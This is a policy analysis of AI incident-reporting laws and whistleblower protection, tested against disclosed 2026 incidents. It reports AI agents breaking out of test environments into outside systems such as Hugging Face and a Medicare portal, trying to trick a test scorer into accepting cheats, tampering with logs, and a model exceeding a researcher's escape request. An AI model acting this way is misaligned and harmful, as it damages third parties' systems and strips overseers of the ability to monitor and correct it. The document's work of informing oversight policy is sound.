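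To test the shutdown of agents, the organisers could plant files, accounts and harmless programs on outside test machines, as if an agent had left them there, and require the developer to find them from its logs. Customers also need to take part in the drill. A hospital or bank could move a small share of its real work to the backup model during a busy hour, check the results, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong.

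An auditor should also use past alerts to measure how long staff took to respond and how many correct warnings they dismissed. If nobody has set a maximum response time in advance, a company can call almost any result a success. OpenAI's 30 minutes would be a reasonable starting point for a training run, but it may be too long for an agent that is already attacking someone else's computers.

No drill can test the recall of published weights. An auditor can check that the developer knows where every copy of its unpublished weights is, including copies held by its cloud partners, and that it would notice if someone made another.

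## What must be reported, how fast and to whom

An incident-reporting law has to specify which events companies must report, what triggers the deadline, how long they then have, who receives the report and how much the public learns. A weak rule on one of these can undermine strict rules on the rest. For example, a 24-hour deadline achieves little if the law covers only events that have already killed someone.

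### California's four kinds of incident

The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
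- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Two of the four require death or bodily injury. The second also requires harm, presumably on the scale of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and its conditions are demanding. It does not cover a model that deceives a customer or one that deceives its developer about something trivial.

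A thief could therefore copy a model's weights and keep them for a year without the developer having to report anything. If the thief then used the model to disable a hospital's computers and a patient died, the theft would become reportable. But the developer would first have to work out that its stolen model was behind the attack, and by then it would be too late for officials to help find the copy.

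According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the changes made to the bill to meet opposition included narrowing some categories to events that "actually result in harm." Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it, though the committee cautions that some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

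SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines the same term more broadly. There, stealing weights counts if it leads to property damage, even if nobody is hurt. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't expand what the company must report.

A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

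The 24-hour rule has a gap because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a model has escaped its developer's control and is about to hurt someone, the loss-of-control category doesn't apply until the first injury. The 24-hour duty wouldn't begin before then unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes. Most developers would surely call the police anyway, but the law wouldn't require it.

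The report can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may correct or add to it later but doesn't have to. The public can also report incidents, but the office can choose whether to review those reports.

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

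The public doesn't see the reports, which are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must also give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year.

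### What starts the clock

SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of "discovering" the incident, but doesn't define that word. Suppose an engineer notices strange log entries on 1 March. By 8 March she has good evidence that a model deceived its monitors and that the deception was dangerous enough to qualify. The company's safety committee formally agrees on 22 March. The report is due on 23 March if the company discovered the incident on 8 March, or on 6 April if it discovered the incident only when the committee agreed.

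Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would leave much less room for delay. Their 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The report would be due on 11 March, whatever the committee later decided. A company couldn't gain time by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion, but it could still avoid learning the facts by not investigating.

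The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is less clear about when the reporting period starts. It gives developers 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred "or" from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The legislature presumably meant whichever comes first, but that isn't in the text, and a developer might argue that it could wait for its committee and report by 25 March.

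### How the laws and bills compare

| Measure | Events that count | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Weight theft or loss of control that injures someone; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Discovering the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; police or similar for urgent reports | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
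| New York RAISE Act | The same four | A determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if urgent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or similar for urgent reports | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same four | Reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if urgent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; police or similar for urgent reports | Yearly anonymised summary, the first by January 2029 |
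| FRONTIER Act | The same four, but no injury needed for weight theft or loss of control | Reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if urgent | Department of Commerce, and states that opt in; police for urgent reports | Yearly anonymised summary to Congress, the first by January 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Interference with a shutdown; 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; concealment by the model; loss of control | Becoming aware | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | No summary required |
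| AI Incident Reporting Act | Evasion of control; weight theft, including some attempts; dangerous capabilities; near misses | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days, less if there is an imminent or ongoing risk | Department of Commerce, which informs congressional leaders | No summary required |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including deaths, weight theft and failures of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the event | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No summary required |

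The three state laws share a definition of what must be reported but differ in how fast and to whom. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's four categories almost word for word. The Illinois Attorney General, who can go to court, would receive the reports directly. The act's reporting section gives no start date, but Davis Wright Tremaine lists reporting among the duties that begin on 1 January 2028.

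The FRONTIER Act changes the definition most. Its U.S. House of Representatives text removes a few words, so that any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control count as critical safety incidents. This also closes the gap in the 24-hour rule, because a loss of control that threatened someone's life would already be a critical safety incident.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control". California doesn't either, but that matters less there because a loss of control counts only if someone was hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act, whether a developer has to report at all could depend on what the term means. A developer might think it means a model that nobody can stop, while an official might include an agent that ignored one instruction and stopped when someone noticed. The bill lets Commerce require more information in each report by regulation, but Congress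 should define the term in the bill.

The AI Kill Switch Act does define it, but its list of incidents leaves out ordinary theft. It requires a report when a model gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but not when a human intruder copies them. If a criminal stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor any of the state definitions would require a report. The FRONTIER Act would require one within 72 hours, the EU code within five days and the AI Incident Reporting Act within seven.

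#### Capabilities and near misses

Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, is the broadest of the American measures. It had a single sponsor and was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce would first have to decide, within 180 days of enactment, which models and developers the bill covers, using capability or other thresholds.

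Those developers would then have to report some things that aren't incidents in the usual sense, including a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons at a dangerous level and evidence that it can speed up AI research without being prompted. A high score on a capability test could therefore require a report before the model had done anything wrong.

The U.S. House of Representatives text also covers near misses. The developer must report a serious incident that was reasonably likely and that only luck or an outsider prevented. For example, a criminal might get past a model's safeguards against weapons advice but fail to understand the answer. A reporting rule based on injury would miss this event because nobody was hurt, even though the developer's controls failed completely.

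The AI Kill Switch Act excludes all structured testing, while Moran's bill excludes deception or evasion only if an evaluation designed to provoke it was the sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in use. Developers would therefore have to judge which tests reveal a real danger and report them.

#### Europe's graded deadlines

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to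 health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Requiring companies to report a power cut sooner than a death seems reasonable, because the power cut may still be spreading when the report arrives, and it may take longer to establish that a model contributed to someone's death. Setting different deadlines for different kinds of incident also avoids a weakness of the AI Kill Switch Act, which allows 15 days to report both an agent that quietly changed a setting and one that killed ten people.

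#### Risks from internal use

Several of the laws also require regular reports even when there has been no incident. A large developer must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act, New York and Illinois allow a different schedule only if officials agree to it. California lets the developer choose any other reasonable schedule, as long as it tells the state what that schedule is.

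These summaries could warn officials about a model the public doesn't know about. But they contain the company's own conclusions, so a developer that has missed a problem will write much the same reassuring summary as one that has no problem.

### Early reports or full ones

Three days after a theft, a developer may know which file is missing but not who took it or how. An early report is still useful if officials can act on it, for example by warning other developers who use the same security software. A complete explanation would help them little if it arrived after the thief had sold the file.

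Short deadlines also have drawbacks. The engineers who understand the incident are busy trying to contain it, and their first theory of the cause is often wrong. A company that fears being held to that theory will have its lawyers write something short and vague. A report filed 15 days later could include tested findings and describe the repair.

It is sensible to require both an early report and later updates. Rep. Moran's bill would require developers to supplement their first report as material information becomes available, including the steps they are taking to reduce the risk. Moran's office says this is meant to encourage good-faith reporting before all the facts are known. The EU code goes further and calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

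California's reports can arrive late and with little detail. Developers have 15 days to file, which should be long enough to learn something about the cause, but the form doesn't require them to give the cause or the remedy, and the law doesn't require a second report. New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines but don't require a follow-up either. A notice within three days and a full account some weeks later would give officials more information than any of the three state laws does.

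### Broad or narrow triggers

A narrow definition of a reportable incident limits paperwork and lets officials concentrate on serious events. But California's definition mostly covers events that officials would hear about anyway, such as a model contributing to 50 deaths. Reporting adds the most when the harm is still small or hasn't happened yet, because the company may be the only one that knows about it.

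A definition can also be too broad. The AI Kill Switch Act can count harmless events as covered incidents, so it might produce a very large number of reports. If a single hypothetical agent carried out 10 million tasks a day and pursued an unintended goal once in every 100,000, it would generate 100 incidents a day, or about 36,500 a year. The department might let companies group similar events together. Without such a rule, an important report could easily go unnoticed among the trivial ones.

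American aviation handles large numbers of minor reports by keeping them separate from accident reports. Airlines and other operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, and the board investigates and publishes its findings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can describe smaller problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received about 2 million in total.

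NASA removes the names before it publishes reports in a searchable database, so other crews can learn from them. A pilot who reports an accidental rule violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, the industry's regulator. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The arrangement works partly because NASA, which receives the reports, can't punish anyone.

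AI laws could copy aviation's division of labour by having developers report stolen weights or a dangerous loss of control within 72 hours, and send a monthly log of minor failures to a body that studies patterns. But the number of reports wouldn't measure how safe the models were. Aviation reports depend on people's willingness to file them, so an increase may mean that flying has become more dangerous or just that people are more willing to report problems.

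Some proposals would make reporting entirely voluntary. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national hub to which laboratories could report failures and dangerous capabilities. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a similar programme, run by the federal standards agency NIST, with common definitions and a national database. These would help researchers compare failures that companies now describe in different ways.

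Voluntary reporting would be a poor replacement for a legal duty. Pilots have good reason to report their mistakes, because radar or a colleague may reveal them anyway and an early report can protect them from a penalty. An AI developer often holds the only record of what its model did, and it gains little from reporting an incident if it expects nobody else to find out.

### Secrecy and public learning

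All three state laws, the AI Kill Switch Act and Moran's bill exempt incident reports from public-records requests, with good reason. A detailed account of how an intruder reached a model's weights could help the next intruder, and companies will be less candid if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers can read everything they write.

Moran's bill would keep a developer's reports secret and also limit how they can be used. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement case. Officials could still act to prevent a danger to the public or punish a failure to report, and a court could hold the developer liable on independent evidence.

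The limit on using reports as evidence resembles the protection that makes pilots willing to report safety problems, but the limit on using them to regulate is harder to defend. If three developers reported that the same safeguard had failed, Commerce could respond to the immediate danger but might have trouble using those reports to require a better safeguard, which is one of the most obvious reasons to collect them.

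Moran's bill would at least require the Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours, of any report that showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Other developers would have no right to be told, even if their own models had the same flaw. Aviation does better, because a pilot at one airline can read what went wrong at another.

NASA's method would be difficult to copy in such a small industry. If only about five large developers file reports, removing the company's name won't hide much. A description of an escaped coding agent would probably identify its maker to anyone who follows the news, and a cautious state agency might publish little more than the total number of reports.

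As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published even that. California's first summary isn't due until January, and New York's and Illinois's come later. California's count will be hard to interpret. A zero could mean that the models were safe, that developers failed to notice or report incidents, or that nothing that went wrong met the law's injury tests.

The office could make the figure more useful by publishing the number in each category, the average time between an incident and its discovery, and the number of reports that described a real failure but fell outside the definition. It could do this without naming any company. New York's regulator may be able to go further, since its law lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It could use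 that power to ask developers what caused each incident and how they fixed it, and then share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

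## Whether the reporting duties would have caught the incidents of 2026

From July 2026 onwards, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents are a good test of the reporting rules because lawmakers want to hear about such events. None is known to have killed or injured anyone, and most happened while a developer was testing a model. SB 53 mostly covers events that hurt someone, and the AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing, so neither would have required companies to report most of the incidents.

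### The incidents and when people learned of them

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking skill broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. They were looking for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

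Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its network. The next day OpenAI's staff connected that activity to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

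The Medicare breach happened earlier but took much longer to become public. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the Medicare health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company was evaluating an unreleased model at the time. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Documents released in the Australian parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company emailed the agency on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month.

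On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had left their test environments and got into three outside organisations (also mentioned in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest one at least three months after it took place.

Meta disclosed similar behaviour by its own models within days of the OpenAI announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Before that disclosure, in July, KQED had listed Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI among the developers that had disclosed no such behaviour, and warned that their silence didn't prove that nothing had happened.

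OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May. The public learned of it from a Reuters report in September, weeks after company officials did.

### How the three measures apply

The table applies California's law and the two federal bills to the public facts about the incidents, assuming that the bills had been in force and that every model was large enough to be covered. "Arguable" means that a developer could reasonably refuse to report. Each answer depends on the quoted words.

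| Incident | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguable: "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Reportable: "Loss of control" | Not reportable: "structured testing" |
| Medicare portal | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Arguable: "Loss of control" | Not reportable: "structured testing" |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Arguable: "Loss of control" | Not reportable: "structured testing" |
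| Meta | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Arguable: "Loss of control" | Not reportable: "structured testing" |
| German website | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Arguable: "Loss of control" | Arguable: "structured testing" |

The answers under SB 53 would change if the models turned out to have also deceived their developers in a sufficiently dangerous way. The answers for a similar breach during testing at Google would be the same as those for Meta.

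Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI could hardly deny that it lost control when hundreds of its agents attacked another company for days without its knowledge. The Medicare case is less clear, because one agent overstepped during one task. Anthropic could argue that its models did what the tests asked but against the wrong targets, so the breaches were its own mistake rather than a loss of control. Commerce could answer that a model attacking a third party's computers is out of control, no matter who made the mistake.

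Whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have covered the German case depends on what the agents were doing at the time. The Act's exclusion covers testing and doesn't mention training, so a developer could not rely on it if the agents were in an ordinary training run. Even then, the bill would apply only if the developer offered the model to others.

### Hugging Face and the injury condition

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require harms that Hugging Face didn't suffer. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the conditions for this fourth kind in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and found that the breach might meet any one of them but did not clearly meet them all.

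The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had simply used every available means of solving the task.

Better evidence arrived in August. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, says the agents spent days trying to trick the test's automatic scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Both the scorer and the logs belonged to OpenAI, so the first condition now looks much easier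 to meet. OpenAI could still argue that a scorer measures performance and is not a safety control.

The second condition excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That wording is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The exclusion fits an earlier case better. In April, an Anthropic researcher asked an early Mythos model to break out of an isolated system, and it did. The exclusion would presumably cover any deception the escape required, but perhaps not what the model did next, which went beyond the researcher's request.

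The hardest condition to meet is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that the breach caused limited financial damage and no physical injury, far short of mass casualties. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if it could cause enough harm. The agents showed that they could carry out such an attack, though not on that scale. OpenAI's own statements also make it harder for the company to argue against reporting. OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its announcement, and described it in its technical report as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

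If the fourth category applied, the report was due on 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. A developer's lawyers could spend most of that time deciding whether the category applied. As Arnold and Llerena argue, officials need incident reports to find out whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, so it makes little sense to require the developer to establish this before reporting.

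Without the injury condition, the loss-of-control category would probably have covered the breach, and nobody would have needed to argue about deception. The condition also makes the duty depend on luck. If the agents had decided that the answers were on a hospital's computers and had disrupted a patient's treatment, OpenAI would have had to report the incident, even though its models would have behaved just as badly and its controls would have failed in the same way.

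### What OpenAI knew before the attack

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline starts running when a company forms a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's technical report gives several dates on which its staff might have formed that belief.

| What OpenAI's staff learned | When | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission | About 26 May | About 29 May |
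| Responders traced suspicious network activity to agents in a hacking test | 27 June | 30 June |
| Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | 5 July | 8 July |
| Evidence connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July |

On the last reading of "loss of control", the FRONTIER Act would have added little, because the report would have been due two days after OpenAI told the public. On any of the other readings, officials would have received a warning at least three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Whether the Act would have given officials early warning therefore depends on how this vague term is interpreted.

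A warning to the Department of Commerce might not have prevented the attack, because officials would have had to read the report, understand it and act, perhaps within three days. A legal duty might have helped more inside OpenAI. In June, the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand at the time the significance of the agents communicating with one another. If the staff on call had also needed to decide whether the law required a report, they might have taken the problem to someone more senior.

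OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Such signals are easier to recognize in hindsight, since a large developer's security team handles many alerts.

### Tests and unreleased models

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have required a report on the Hugging Face breach. The U.S. House of Representatives text excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. Tom's Hardware also concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency power.

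The government's one decent reply would be that the break-in was not red-teaming, because the bill says red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment and OpenAI plainly did not control Hugging Face's servers. But the break-in could still count as "other structured testing", which has no such limit, because the agents were still trying to pass the test when they broke in.

The exclusion makes sense because developers should look for dangerous behaviour before release, and they might look less hard if they had to report each discovery to Homeland Security. But that reason no longer applies once a test harms an outsider. Congress could keep the exclusion for events that stay inside the test environment and require a report when the model reaches someone else's computers.

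Even without the exclusion, the bill applies to a company only if the company makes the technology available to a third party. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI told CyberScoop that only a small number of its staff used that model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offered to customers, played a smaller part. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied part of a private data set into a public one. OpenAI therefore could not have relied on this condition to exclude the whole incident. If the research model had acted alone, though, the bill would not have covered the attack even outside a test.

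Ted Lieu nevertheless said in August that unauthorised hacks by AI models made his bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill*, 2026). The bill would cover similar hacks by a product in ordinary use, but it is much less suited to the period before release, when developers may turn off safeguards to measure what a model can do.

The EU's rules may have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that developers must report serious incidents once they have placed a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model.

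### Medicare and the late discovery

The Medicare case shows the limits of a reporting deadline. In Australian time, the breach took place on 19 June, OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, and its email arrived on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell the victim.

SB 53 would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt. If SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act had both covered the breach, and assuming OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the California report would have been due on 27 August and the federal report on 15 August. Both dates are well before 10 September, so either deadline would have shortened the delay after discovery. Neither would have affected the first 54 days, when OpenAI had the evidence in its records but didn't know it was there.

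A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a reason not to look for breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched its old records after the Hugging Face attack, and a developer that never searched would have had nothing to report. Starting the deadline at the breach itself would be unfair, though, because a company would be breaking the law before it knew that anything had happened.

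Searching is also expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models examine about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised chips. The laws leave unclear whether a company has discovered an incident if an automated reviewer flags one agent's run among billions and no employee reads the flag for a month. Regulators could settle this by giving companies a fixed time to review flags.

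A duty to monitor would address the longer delay. OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare breach fits that description, which doesn't require an injury.

Monitoring may already have sped up OpenAI's reporting. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, this allowed OpenAI to alert the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, whereas Services Australia had waited 83 days for an alert. One quick response, made while OpenAI was under intense scrutiny, is limited evidence,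 but a shorter deadline alone could not have reduced the delay nearly as much.

#### Telling the right people

Even a prompt report under the American measures would have gone to officials in Sacramento or Washington, not to Services Australia. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires those officials or the developer to tell the victim. A duty to notify victims, which OpenAI now supports, would be more useful in such a case, because the victim can fix the flaw in its own system.

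The notice also has to reach someone who will read it. OpenAI sent its email to Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's cybersecurity team saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's main cybersecurity officials learned of the breach only nine days after the email. Some of that delay was the Australian government's fault, but a law could reduce such delays by naming an office that must receive these notices.

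Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected. He said the company had since learned it was better to give partial information early. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting rule for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one.

### What California's officials received

No report of a critical safety incident to California had become public by early December 2026, but a company may still have filed one. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center accepts reports confidentially, and they are exempt from public-records requests. A company could also have reported an incident that the law didn't require it to report.

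On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence of log tampering, which bears directly on the deception category. In a later statement to Mission Local, the office said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

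His answer may well be right, but any developer with a similar incident can now cite it as a reason not to file. If the office believes the later evidence changes the answer, it should say so publicly.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is hard for outsiders to check because the reports are secret.

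SB 53 requires companies to submit regular summaries of risk from internal use. OpenAI could have included the warnings it received in May and June in these summaries, but only if its staff had recognised the risk. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a report to a risk assessment can encourage a company to skip the assessment or do it badly, unless the law also sets minimum requirements.

State attorneys general have used other powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. Investigations and subpoenas can uncover more than an incident report would, but officials generally have to hear about an incident before they can use them.

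Senator Scott Wiener says that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state published recommendations in November for stronger legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies.

### Whether voluntary disclosure was enough

OpenAI's defenders can point out that the public learned a great deal about the Hugging Face breach even though no AI law clearly required OpenAI to report it. The company announced its role the day after discovering it. In August it published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving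 its agents. An SB 53 report could have been a short description that only officials saw.

But Hugging Face had announced the attack five days before OpenAI did, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Someone would probably have identified OpenAI eventually. OpenAI's openness in July is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if the victim did not know about the attack.

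OpenAI also decided what the outside investigators could examine. Greenblatt says the company defined the incident as the events of 7 to 13 July. Mission Local gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, but both periods leave out the warning in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise, so the findings on the agents' behaviour seem reliable. The company's conduct received much less independent scrutiny. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode AI, told Mission Local that it remained an open question what OpenAI knew and when.

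The Medicare breach is a better test of voluntary disclosure, because the victim hadn't noticed it. Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. The company deserves some credit for sending it, but by then it had known about the breach for about a month. In the German case, the public heard from journalists first. On this evidence, voluntary disclosure tends to come late, and companies choose much of what outsiders learn. The record may also make voluntary disclosure look better than it is, because it leaves out incidents that companies have kept quiet.

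SB 53 did not require a report on either the Medicare or the German case. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on whether officials could learn something new about the risks from an event. They suggest covering unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach would fall into all three categories, and the Medicare breach into at least the last. Under their proposal, officials could also adjust the rules and demand more detail, and companies would have longer to report less urgent incidents.

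A broader duty would mean more reports, but probably a manageable number if it covered only breaches of other organisations' security. OpenAI's search goes back to November 2025, and by October the company had notified just over 100 organisations as a result. Even if each notice had required a separate report, officials would have received about ten a month from OpenAI.

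## Whistleblower protection: what the law covers and whether insiders speak

Most American whistleblower law protects people who report that their employer has broken the law. This works fairly well in banking or aviation, where regulators have spent decades banning dangerous practices. But much dangerous work on frontier AI is still legal. In most states, a company can train a model that is good at breaking into computers and let its own staff use it before anyone has tested it properly. An engineer who thinks this is reckless may have no violation to report.

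Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a patchwork of existing protections. One federal law covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Private-sector workers have protection in particular fields, such as securities fraud, and most states protect only reports of illegal acts. New York's general whistleblower law also covers dangers to public health and safety, so the lack of a whistleblower section in the state's RAISE Act matters less than it would elsewhere.

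### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In 2024, OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned) if he didn't sign, but he refused. After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise.

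That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, quotes their main complaint: "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements against people who raised concerns about risk. They also wanted an anonymous way to reach a company's board, regulators and independent experts, and the freedom to go public if that failed.

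The companies have since changed some of their rules. OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns. In October 2024, Anthropic promised in its safety framework not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Employees have little recourse if a company drops such a promise.

The dispute also helped win over some Republicans. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, people had sometimes seen whistleblower laws as a pro-labour Democratic cause. The institute thinks the OpenAI contracts and growing conservative distrust of large technology companies changed that.

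### What SB 53 protects

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protected any employee who reported a suspected violation to the government or a manager. SB 53 widened that protection by creating new violations to report, such as publishing a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also gives extra protection to "covered employees", which it defines as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a danger even if the developer has broken no law, as long as the danger is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk. It can come from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those too small to count as frontier models.

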